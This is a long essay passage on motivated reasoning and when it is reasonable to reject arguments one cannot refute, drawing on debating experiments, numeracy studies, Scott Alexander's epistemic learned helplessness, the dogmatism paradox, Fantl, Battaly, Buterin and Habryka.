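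Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues put more emphasis on when people stop reasoning. In their account, people reason in much the same way whatever they want to believe, but they stop, or "freeze", at different points depending on whether they like the conclusion they have reached so far. Kunda thought that wishes also change which ideas come to mind.

Wanting to be accurate sometimes helps. If people know before they see the evidence that they will have to justify their judgement to others, they think about it in more depth and rely less on first impressions. Learning this afterwards makes no difference, apparently because they have already taken in the evidence carelessly. Effort also can't make up for a bad method. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details, because they were trying harder to use all the information they had.

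### Arguing for a side chosen at random

In many of these studies, people who wanted different things also had different histories, so it is hard to be sure that their wishes affected their beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters know this, so they learn nothing about which side is right from the side they are given.

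*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes, answered a survey and then debated for about an hour. Most answered another survey afterwards, before they knew who had won.

In the surveys, debaters estimated how likely it was that certain claims were true, each of which would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good. They also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates held on it at the same time. Their own skill couldn't affect those debates, so this measured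 their faith in the case itself. Accurate answers to both kinds of question gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before the competition began, the two groups had the same beliefs about the facts. The table shows how much their beliefs differed once they had sides to argue for.

| Measure | Gap after preparing | Gap after the debate |
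|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case (online competitions) | 6.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Choice between charities (nine-step scale) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The first gap between the charities was too small to rule out chance. The other gaps are modest but clear, and took only fifteen minutes of preparation to produce. On average, the debaters came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. To that extent, the debaters persuaded themselves by searching for arguments on one side and then failing to allow for how one-sided the search had been.

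An hour of hearing the other side did little to close the gaps between debaters assigned to opposite sides, although they did take in opposing arguments. At the online competitions, the number of these they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Debating did reduce factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this political gap shrank because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, while the gaps between assigned sides remained because everyone was defending the side they had been given. At the online competitions, the effect of the assigned side on factual beliefs was still 80% as large the next day.

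Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 euros to 50 had no clear effect either. If loyalty to their side had made debaters give answers they didn't believe, the larger prize should have led to more honest answers. It seems more likely that they believed what they said.

The shifts were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory experiments. Laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people are easy to divide, or published mainly their stronger results. But debaters argue for a side for only an hour or so. A politician or company founder may make the same case every day for years, and these experiments can't show how far that would shift someone's beliefs.

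### Does fooling oneself help to fool others?

In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to keep track of the truth while hiding it, and may give the lie away by seeming nervous. Someone who believes the false claim has neither problem, so they should be more convincing.

If this is right, people should become more confident when they expect to have to persuade someone, and their confidence should make them more persuasive. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, summarises a laboratory experiment in which Schwardmann and van der Weele found both effects. People took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well were more confident.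 The experimenters also manipulated people's confidence directly, and found that higher confidence made people more persuasive, through both what they said and how they behaved.

The debating competitions gave weaker support. Judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs about the facts happened to suit their side, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Even if the link is real, those debaters may have known better arguments for their side.

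Mercier and Sperber instead explain self-persuasion as a side effect of reasoning, which they say evolved for arguing with other people. On their view, people are good at finding arguments for their own side, and those arguments then convince them too. Schwardmann and colleagues say their results can't distinguish this explanation from von Hippel and Trivers's theory, since both predict that debaters will come to believe their own case.

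Either way, the belief cost the debaters only about 2 euros in expected winnings from a 50-euro prize, compared with judges who answered the same questions. Even a slight advantage in the debate might be worth that. But the man with the cottage has nobody else to persuade, so he gains no such advantage, and if he is wrong he will spend three hours a day on a train.

### Intelligence and bias

A cleverer person should be better at noticing weak arguments, but may also be better at inventing them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested which ability matters more when people look at political data.

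In one experiment, 1,111 American adults were asked to read a small table of results from an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is much larger than 107 and decide that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the results favour gun control.

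Kahan and colleagues presented numbers like these to some people as results for a skin cream and to others as results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They also varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, people's answers depended on their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among those who were best with numbers. These people seemed to do the harder calculation only when they disliked the obvious answer.

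Kahan and colleagues thought this could make sense for the individual. Someone who is wrong about gun control or climate change hardly suffers for it, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy. But they can lose the trust of friends and coworkers by disagreeing with them. So people have a reason to believe what their group believes, and clever people can find better evidence for those beliefs.

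The result became famous, but most attempts to repeat it have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six failed replications, three mixed results and one success, by an independent team in Australia. Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in early failed replications didn't represent the American public well enough. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would be suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics.

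People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But being good with numbers helped people just as much when the right answer went against their politics as when it suited them. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original finding. Political bias made a 19-point difference among people in the lower half for numerical ability and only a 2-point difference among those in the upper half, though this contrast could have been due to chance.

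Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no sign that Democrats and Republicans read the figures differently. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found motivated reasoning, but inconclusive evidence on whether numerical ability changes how far people lean towards their own side.

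The claim that intelligence makes political bias worse therefore has little support. The large American study suggests that people who are good with numbers get more answers right, including unwelcome ones, but are still more likely to get an answer right when they like it. In all these experiments, anyone who did the arithmetic could work out the correct answer from the table, so the results don't show whether clever people are better at explaining away a result they have read correctly, as the man with the cottage did with his sister's article.

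Debaters with more experience than most shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others, but were just as prone to overrate the strength of their case.

People tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described well-known errors of reasoning to people and asked them how prone they and others were to each one. Most thought others were more prone. More intelligent people had a blind spot at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger.

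An intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average could be right, so a gap between how biased people think they are and how biased they think others are doesn't prove that anyone is mistaken. But West and his colleagues also tested people for the errors themselves, and those who had no blind spot were no better at avoiding them. So admitting to being as biased as everyone else isn't enough to make a person less biased.

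The psychologist Emily Pronin suggests that the blind spot arises because people judge others by what they do, but look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, where they find only their reasons. This fits Kunda's account, in which a one-sided search feels objective to the person doing it. The debating competitions suggest that people can predict a bias and still be subject to it. The judges, experienced debaters themselves, correctly predicted that debaters would come to believe their own side, and overestimated the shift in factual beliefs by about a third.

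### When everything seems clear

People can also stop too early without preferring any particular answer. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that they often stop because they feel they have understood. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought about something enough.
2. They often use their feelings for this. Confusion is a signal to keep thinking, and clarity is a signal to stop.
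3. Something can feel clear to people who don't understand it. They could only make sure that they understood it by carrying on with the inquiry.
4. A set of ideas can produce the feeling by making it easy to sort things into categories, connect them and explain them.
5. People who accept such ideas will therefore tend to stop examining them before they find the flaws.

Nguyen presents the second step as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The best evidence for it is that people tend to believe statements they find easy to process, as in the experiments on repetition. But accepting a piece of trivia is very different from giving up an inquiry into how the world works, and those experiments didn't measure when people stop inquiring.

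If the hypothesis is right, false ideas have an advantage, because someone who only wants to attract believers can leave out the exceptions and the parts nobody understands yet, which an accurate description of the world has to include. Nguyen compares this to a restaurant that can make its food more delicious because it doesn't have to make it healthy.

Nguyen describes working at a university that scored every course on its "learning outcomes" and combined the scores into totals for the department and the university. The system had reasonable administrative purposes. It made it easy to show that teaching was going well, and everyone knew how to respond to the numbers. But people who got used to it could easily stop asking whether the scores measured a good education, even if nobody intended it.

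Conspiracy theories are especially good at producing the feeling of clarity. A believer in a flat Earth told CNN that life and the universe had become "more manageable". Once someone accepts that governments and scientists are hiding the truth, they can quickly explain a photograph of a round Earth, an astronaut's memoirs and a teacher's impatience. The ease of these explanations makes the theory seem even clearer. Some theories predict that experts will reject them, so believers count the rejection as a successful prediction.

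Believers in a conspiracy theory are mistaken to count experts' rejection as support just because the theory predicted it. They also need to consider how likely experts would be to reject the theory if it were false. Suppose experts would reject it 90% of the time if it were true and 99% of the time if it were false. Their rejection would then be slightly more likely if the theory were false, so it would count slightly against the theory.

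Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates. A student who learns it suddenly sees why the coasts of Africa and South America match, why earthquakes occur mostly in narrow belts and why there are fossils of sea creatures high in the Himalayas. She can soon explain things her teacher never mentioned. Her experience may be just like the flat-Earther's. If a true theory and a false one are equally likely to produce this feeling of sudden understanding, the feeling isn't evidence for either of them.

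Plate tectonics has better evidence than the flat-Earth theory. If new sea floor forms along ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock on both sides of a ridge should carry matching stripes that record past reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Geologists found these stripes, and a mismatch would have been strong evidence against the theory. A flat-Earther, however, can explain away any number of photographs from space by saying that a conspiracy forged them.

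But the student may not know about the stripes. If she accepts plate tectonics just because everything seemed to fit, she has reasoned no better than the flat-Earther and was only luckier to have good teachers. A better reason is that geologists have tested the theory and she has grounds to trust them. People who believe a conspiracy theory learn from it to reject this kind of reason.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen thinks this may be right for a scientific community that can work on a problem for generations, but argues that an individual deciding how to vote or what to buy can't test everything and needs some signal for when to stop investigating. Nguyen's remedy is to learn to be suspicious of ideas that are unusually pleasant and explain everything with little effort,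 as people have learned to be wary of snacks that taste a little too good.

This should be a reason to look at the idea again rather than reject it, since plate tectonics would fail the same test and some conspiracies are real. President Nixon's staff, for example, tried to cover up their part in the Watergate burglary. A student who looks again at plate tectonics will still accept it after an afternoon's reading. But unless he decides beforehand what would change his mind, a flat-Earther who looks again may keep his theory too, because he can use it to explain away anything he finds.

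## When to reject an argument one cannot answer

Someone who can't find anything wrong with an argument for a strange conclusion can either accept the conclusion or reject it without knowing where the argument fails. Rejecting it is sometimes more reasonable, even though it looks stubborn.

### Rival histories of the ancient world

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

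He escaped by reading other writers of the same kind. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, for example, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Most of the theories had to be false, yet nearly all had convinced him, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years becoming an expert, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

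Alexander calls this policy *epistemic learned helplessness*. Someone who follows it isn't moved by arguments in areas where they can't tell good ones from bad. He applies it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But in the version he later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, he argues that most people should apply it much more widely, because a politician or a smooth-talking partner could otherwise argue them into anything.

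### What a convincing argument is worth

Alexander describes his policy as the correct Bayesian response. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone argues for it, and that true claims of this kind get a convincing argument 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing a convincing argument raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. If clever advocates can find a convincing argument for 90% of the false claims too, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

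| How often false claims get a convincing argument | Claim that started at 1% | Claim that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23% | 97% |
| 30% | 3% | 75% |
| 90% | 1% | 50% |

The same feeling of conviction can therefore justify near certainty in one field and nothing at all in another. A person who knows carpentry well may be in the top row for an explanation of how to build a staircase, but in the bottom row for one about the Bronze Age.

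Reading several rival theories helps to show which row one is in. Suppose five mutually exclusive theories have each convinced a reader. At least four are false, so at least four false theories out of four have passed. If the reader began with no idea how often false theories would convince them, a standard estimate is now five in six, or 83%. A convincing argument would then raise a 1% claim only to about 1.1%. (This overstates the problem if the reader picked the five most famous theories, since false theories that convince nobody don't become famous.)

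The calculation doesn't support refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that an argument is right, as Alexander imagines doing when he hears a good argument about the Bronze Age. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true, it still has a 1% chance after someone makes a worthless argument for it, and 1% is sometimes enough to act on. A hiker who sees no merit in a stranger's argument that a mushroom is poisonous should still not eat the mushroom.

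It also matters that Alexander asked the professors, because someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones can still learn a lot from the verdict of people who can. Suppose historians who examine a claim accept 80% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. If a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, their acceptance would raise that to 29%, and their rejection would lower it to 0.2%.

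### Can people check for themselves?

The first commenter on Alexander's original post thought he was giving up too early. When a strange claim would be interesting if true, the commenter checks Wikipedia and reads a scholarly paper, then reads more papers or asks experts if still unsure. Even without training in biology, a reader can notice whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a theory needs five assumptions to hold at once. The commenter had read many racists and homeopaths without being persuaded by them. Another reader replied that some people with science doctorates sound just as confident and think global warming is a hoax.

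Another commenter suggested testing arguments against reality. Alexander replied that cranks do worst on questions that are easy to test, so testing is least useful on the questions where people most need help. On questions that are harder to test, studies conflict, and a clever advocate has a lot of freedom in choosing which ones to believe.

Chris Hallquist, who had followed the dispute between evolutionists and creationists, found that it eventually becomes clear which side is right. Alexander considered that dispute unusual because evolution is so well established that a good creationist argument merely seems like skilled sophistry, and because a community of evolutionists, including some experts, answers creationists point by point. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory. Hallquist's other, more widely useful suggestion is that anyone who accepts a single argument without looking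 further is trusting its author not to have left anything out. A reader may see no flaw in an argument even when something important is missing.

Learned helplessness works only as well as the authorities one falls back on. Alexander admitted that *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking the consensus on nutrition, frightened him because it made a strong case that the medical establishment could be badly wrong. He had no good way to decide whether it was like Velikovsky's pseudohistory. He also noted that people who grow up around believers in astrology will find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work. If they reject weird ideas, they will keep believing in it.

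Authorities can also make dangerous arguments. A law student who commented on the repost while researching the history of eugenics reported that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The admired justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis were in the majority when the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reason. He may have been following his Catholic faith, or he may have been right by luck. Someone who deferred to the leading judges and scientists of the time would have accepted the law.

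Alexander is glad that some people never learn to reject arguments they cannot answer, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. But he thinks they are also more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists. One commenter would have accepted more homeopaths and terrorists if the public became more rational. Alexander expected many new ones for each person whose reasoning improved. Neither had figures, and whether the change would be worthwhile depends on how well the people in question can judge arguments.

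### The dogmatism paradox

Learned helplessness rests on a low opinion of one's own judgement. Philosophers have also studied an argument for ignoring evidence that starts from confidence. Saul Kripke devised it, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. Suppose a traveller has checked her itinerary and knows that her flight leaves at five:

1. She knows that the flight leaves at five.
2. If it leaves at five, any evidence that it leaves at another time is evidence against a truth, and so is misleading.
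3. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. She should therefore disregard any evidence that her flight leaves at another time.

The conclusion is absurd, even though each premise seems reasonable. If she hears an announcement that the flight leaves at three, she should take it seriously. The same reasoning would also let people ignore all evidence against anything they know.

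Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before the announcement, the traveller knows that any evidence for a different time would be misleading. Afterwards, she no longer knows that the flight leaves at five, so she no longer knows that the announcement is misleading. The first premise is therefore no longer true when she would need it to dismiss the announcement.

This explains why she shouldn't ignore the announcement once she has heard it. But as Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, it doesn't explain why she shouldn't put in earplugs beforehand, while she still knows when the flight leaves. It also doesn't explain why she shouldn't take a pill that stops her from changing her mind, or avoid anyone who might disagree.

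Many philosophers answer with probabilities. Suppose the traveller is 95% sure that her flight leaves at five and thinks it otherwise leaves at three. The departures board is right 99% of the time. If she makes 10,000 such trips without looking at the board, she will be wrong on about 500 of them. When the board contradicts her, she will usually be the one who is mistaken. If she always believes it, she will give up a false belief 495 times and a true one 95 times, and she will be wrong on only about 100 trips.

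Salow thinks this answer commits people to more than they need. It implies either that knowledge matters little to decisions, or that the traveller stops knowing her departure time whenever she wonders whether to check it. Salow instead considers what a person should expect new evidence to show. Someone who reads in *The Times* that Arsenal won will normally expect *The Guardian* to report the same result, so they have no reason to avoid it. If they think *The Guardian* might report a defeat, and that this would change their mind, avoiding the paper affects their belief only if it reports a defeat. But when they suppose that it does, they can't still be sure that Arsenal won, so they can't be sure that avoiding the paper would protect a true belief.

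Both answers assume that people will respond correctly to the evidence they find. Salow notes that avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic when people won't respond correctly to it. Alexander expects to respond badly to books like Velikovsky's, so the standard objections to dogmatism don't rule out his refusal to read another one.

### Keeping a belief without finding the flaw

Harman and Salow try to escape the dogmatist's conclusion. Jeremy Fantl accepts it for some beliefs, including controversial ones. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), calls an argument apparently flawless if someone has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a mistake. To be open-minded towards an argument, a person must be willing to become less confident in that situation. Fantl thinks that people sometimes shouldn't be. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open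 Mind and Replies*, sets out the case in three steps:

1. People can sometimes know that something is true even though they face an apparently flawless argument against it.
2. If they know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

It follows that people who know an argument's conclusion is false should sometimes disregard the argument, whether or not they can answer it.

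The first step is easy to accept in some cases. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and many people can't say what is wrong with his arguments but still know that things move. Similarly, someone who sees a rabbit come out of an empty hat shouldn't doubt physics because they can't explain the trick. Fantl goes further and applies the same reasoning to climate change, the assassination of President Kennedy and the existence of God.

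He also argues that amateurs can often dismiss an argument more easily than experts. Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 99% sure of something. If they are wrong, the best argument against their belief has a 90% chance of seeming flawless to either of them. If they are right, it still has a 60% chance of seeming flawless to the amateur, who doesn't understand the subject well, but only a 3% chance of seeming flawless to the expert. If both find the argument flawless, the amateur should still be 98.5% sure, but the expert only 77%.

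It seems odd that knowing less should let someone stay more confident. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested that an amateur should lower her confidence because an expert who couldn't answer the argument would do so. Fantl replied that the amateur can expect a real expert to find the flaw. If she learns that an expert has tried and failed, she may lose her knowledge too. That seems right. In the example, her confidence should then also fall to about 77%, since the expert's failure is much stronger evidence than her own.

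A reviewer of the book objected that someone who can't judge arguments against climate science probably can't judge the arguments for it either, so it isn't clear how they knew it was right in the first place. Fantl answers that their belief may have a different kind of support, as when laypeople know that chlorophyll makes plants green. The reviewer thinks such beliefs rest mainly on trust in experts, which is hard to deny, since few people have tested chlorophyll for themselves. But this doesn't apply to rejecting Zeno's arguments against motion, because people can see things move.

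Fantl also thinks that a belief can count as knowledge because its truth feels obvious. Nobody has to study ethics to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. But the planter who was outraged at the idea of freeing the people he had enslaved would have said that his view felt obvious too.

The main difficulty with Fantl's principle is that people who only think they know something will use it as readily as people who actually know it. Fantl admits this, but says the same is true of any rule with a condition. For example, it is safe to give a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. That rule is true even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill a guest by following it. Fantl's principle may also be true, but it is harder to apply. A cook can read the label, but a person who wrongly thinks they know something may have no way to find out except by listening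 to the arguments they are ignoring.

Even if people shouldn't be open to an argument, they might still discuss it for the sake of someone who believes it. Fantl imagines a friend who has come to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers, and who wants to discuss it point by point. Pretending to be open to persuasion would deceive the friend, but admitting that nothing could change one's mind would probably seem condescending. Fantl thinks a charismatic person can avoid both problems, but he doesn't trust himself to do it.

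### Closed minds in hostile surroundings

*Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (Heather Battaly, 2018) begins with a man called Paul, who believes that criminals can never change. He scrolls past articles supporting programmes that help prisoners return to society, and disengages when a conversation turns to educating prisoners, without ever asking whether these ideas have merit. Battaly regards closed-mindedness as a vice in ordinary cases like this, but as a virtue in surroundings hostile to knowledge.

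On this view, open-mindedness helps only when enough of what people hear is worth hearing. In a country where the state controls every newspaper and school, a woman who remembers what happened during a massacre could gradually lose that knowledge by giving each official account a fair hearing, so she does better to stop listening. She only has to be right about the massacre and about who is lying, whereas Alexander's reader of ancient history has to doubt their own judgement in general.

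But cult members also think they are right to reject arguments they cannot answer. Cults often warn their members in advance that outsiders will lie to them, a practice that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. When outsiders then disagree, they seem to confirm the warning. Such warnings can also be sensible. A university's IT department tells students that it will never ask for their passwords, and that anyone who asks for them is a fraud. A friend of the philosopher Charles Peirce once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade.

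Suppose one American voter trusts sources that told her Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that anyone who denied it was lying. Another trusts sources that told him Donald Trump won and that anyone who denied that was lying. If each may ignore anyone accused of lying, neither should change their mind, whatever the other shows them. Only the first voter is right, yet both seem to be following their evidence. If the second voter had heard the first voter's sources before his own, the same reasoning would have led him to believe Biden won.

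Liars also warn others about honest people, so a warning alone does little to show whom to trust. The student can check by phoning the IT department on its published number, and will find that it doesn't want the password. The voters can look at court rulings and recounts, including those run by officials of the losing party. Distrust is also safer when it has some basis other than disagreement with the conclusion, which alone is weak evidence that a source is unreliable. People distrust *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, because it makes up its stories, and would distrust it even if they liked the headline.

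Closed-mindedness can therefore protect knowledge a person already has, but it can't help them find out whether they have any. The woman who remembers the massacre was there, so she has a better reason to stop listening than someone who heard about it from one side first.

### Arguments that can justify anything

When people can't tell whether they or their sources are reliable, they can still examine the type of argument. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes asking how hard it would be to misuse a style of thinking to justify whatever one had already decided to do for other reasons. ("Galaxy brain" is internet slang for overly clever reasoning.) He argues that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing," and compares the idea to falsifiability in science.

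The bottom row of the earlier table applies to arguments from benefits in the distant future. If a minister says that a dam will benefit people a thousand years from now, a rival could just as easily say the same of leaving the river undammed. Almost any policy has some imaginable path to a better distant future, so having one hardly distinguishes good policies from bad ones. A survey of how many homes the dam would supply next year is much harder to interpret to suit either side.

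People can use the test without finding the flaw in an argument. They only have to try arguing for the opposite conclusion in the same way. But an argument can fail the test and still have a correct conclusion, so the dam may still be a good idea, and some questions do depend on the distant future. Arguments also pass or fail by degree, since a determined person can twist even a survey.

Buterin recommends two defences. One is to have firm moral rules that override clever reasoning, so that someone who has resolved never to steal doesn't have to refute each new case for stealing. The other is to avoid incentives that would distort one's thinking. He takes some of his examples from AI and cryptocurrency, and advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for companies that speed up progress towards fully autonomous AI. The two defences support each other, because someone who is paid to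 reach a certain conclusion may choose rules that permit it. People who never reconsider their rules will also not find out if any are wrong.

### When information may be hostile

A persuader who knows which test someone uses can prepare an argument that passes it. In *Paranoia*, Oliver Habryka (2025) asks what people do when capable opponents anticipate how they judge. He starts with an economic model called the market for lemons. Suppose good used cars are worth $10,000 to buyers, and their owners won't sell for less than $8,000. Bad cars, or lemons, look the same but are worth $2,000. If one car in ten is a lemon, the average car is worth $9,200 and good cars still sell. If half are lemons, the average car is worth $6,000. Buyers won't pay more than that, so owners of good cars keep them and only lemons are left for sale.

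In Habryka's story, buyers can't simply rely on having each car inspected, because the salesman also owns an inspection business and another that certifies the inspectors. Habryka doesn't think anyone has a general solution to this problem. He describes three things people do instead, all of which can look insane from outside but are often reasonable.

The first is to stop taking in information. Habryka says that he began ignoring the US Centers for Disease Control early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because he thought it had misled people about masks and he couldn't tell which of its scientists to trust. Courts do something similar when they keep potentially misleading evidence from juries. But this also shuts out good information. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams calculated that the enemy had about 600,000 fighters, more than twice the number previously assumed. A superior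 rejected even a reduced figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and the agency settled on 299,000. Accepting only official numbers protected the government from stray claims, but it left the government relying on an official number that was wrong.

The second is to get rid of the deceivers. Most organisations that work well punish lying, but skilled liars are hard to catch, and a purge can hit many innocent people. Even afterwards, it is hard to judge whether the people punished were guilty. In 1953, when the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for spying, many people around the world thought they were innocent. Decoded Soviet messages that the government released in 1995 showed that Julius had run a productive spy ring. Habryka warns that a purge can also leave an organisation with only its most competent schemers.

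The third strategy is to become unpredictable, since an opponent can't exploit a reaction they can't foresee. President Nixon, for example, wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was angry enough to use nuclear weapons. This strategy is dangerous when it could lead to nuclear war. For someone judging ideas, it might mean checking a few claims at random, so that nobody knows which ones they can safely make up.

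Habryka conjectures, with supporting examples, that hostile information explains much of why decisions in many fields have got worse even though people know more. Under the lemons model, learned helplessness may also have a drawback that Alexander doesn't discuss. If listeners treat every convincing argument in a field as worthless, someone with a sound argument gains nothing by making it and may not bother. The remaining arguments will then be worse on average, giving listeners even more reason to ignore them.

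### Taking ideas too seriously, or not seriously enough

People who take ideas seriously change what they believe, and often how they live, when they meet an argument they can't fault. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, warned that this leaves them open to memes that are good at taking over people's minds and getting them to spread the memes. Such ideas have subtle flaws that are very hard to reason through, so a clever person may only become more convinced. They don't notice anything wrong, because the arguments seem compelling. Gao suggested imagining that an oracle has revealed that there is a magic phrase nobody can tell apart from a very compelling argument. This might make people pause before letting an argument persuade them to give away all their money.

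Gao was equally worried about the opposite mistake. Someone who never takes a compelling argument seriously will ignore anything new, including things they should pay attention to.

One reply was that no argument brainwashes everyone who reads it sincerely. Some arguments look good at first and turn out badly, but taking an idea seriously includes looking hard for counterarguments. This is probably true, and it eases the most extreme version of Gao's worry. But an idea can do a lot of harm even if it fools only a few of the people it reaches. And Alexander did look for counterarguments to Velikovsky, but found that arguments from either side convinced him.

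Another participant asked whether people who take ideas seriously fall for more bad ideas or just different ones. Gao thought many people are socially conservative and live much as they expected to, whatever ideas they encounter. The participant doubted such people were very different from those who take ideas seriously. A person who says they value family is also acting on an idea, and may have absorbed it without examining it. Someone who refuses new arguments avoids new mistakes but keeps the old ones, like the belief in astrology.

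Several people suggested ways to get some of the benefit of new ideas with less of the risk. Ideas about daily life give quick feedback, so someone who tries sleeping in several short naps a day will soon notice if it goes badly. People can also explore an idea fully without acting on it as soon as they agree with it. And if a new idea is both simple and clearly better than what everyone does, it is worth asking why people don't do it already.

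Richard Ngo agreed with Gao about the danger but thought that virtue and emotional health also protect people. Gao replied that very virtuous people can become martyrs who refuse to do things that would help, and that people who meditate too much may end up wanting nothing. Ngo was unsure how far the solution is to become selectively dumber, but hoped that some changes, such as being less anxious, would make people harder to fool without making them worse thinkers. Ngo thought anxiety might be an exception, though, because it may have helped people notice the risks of AI.

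### More philosophy or less?

Ngo had earlier argued with Wei Dai about whether careful philosophy makes people safer. Dai wants more people to base their moral views on careful reasoning instead of competition for status. Ngo places more trust in broad rules, such as not killing people, that have worked well in many settings. Nobody can predict all the effects of an action on other people, so such a rule may do better than a detailed plan even if nobody knows exactly why it works. Ngo also observed that educated elites have often been the most fervent believers in communism and other ideologies, while ordinary people have taken them less seriously. If so, the world might be safer with less philosophy.

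Dai replied that most of what people call philosophy wasn't careful. For example, Dai blamed the vague idea of natural rights for encouraging reformers such as Sun Yat-sen to turn China from a monarchy into a democratic republic almost overnight. Dai argued that if they had understood rights as something courts and customs have to build up slowly, they might have moved more gradually and avoided the chaos that followed. Dai also gave examples of philosophy doing good, such as the concept of the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, the mistake of treating whatever is natural as good), which had weakened many bad moral theories.

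Ngo objected that Dai's argument relied too much on the word "careful". Ngo thinks most academic philosophy is bad, and often worse than laypeople's intuitions. Dai's favourite examples of careful thinkers had made serious mistakes too. By Buterin's test, this is a weakness in Dai's position. If every philosophical disaster is called careless after the fact, no disaster can be evidence against careful philosophy. Dai would need to say beforehand which thinkers are careful, and then see how their ideas turn out.

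But Ngo's evidence isn't much stronger, because both sides rely on a handful of cases they chose. Elites have also led movements against slavery and for religious toleration, and ordinary people who ignored the arguments for those causes didn't have better judgement. Nor can anyone test how a more gradual reform would have turned out in China.

They disagreed less about how to handle new ideas. Ngo reported getting good ideas by proposing many half-formed ones and improving them. Dai had no objection, as long as people didn't sound too sure of such ideas and they discouraged others from taking them too seriously. Dai was even reluctant to spread ideas among people who might act on them overconfidently.

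Dai also conceded that a little philosophy may make people worse before more of it makes them better, so he doesn't push random people to study it. A student who has learned enough to doubt the rule against lying, but not enough to see why it is useful, might do better with no philosophy. If Dai is right, advice to think harder will help some people and harm others. People harmed by it may feel just as careful as those it helps, so to tell whether it is harming them they would have to check how their earlier conclusions turned out.

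## Finding patterns in one's own past errors

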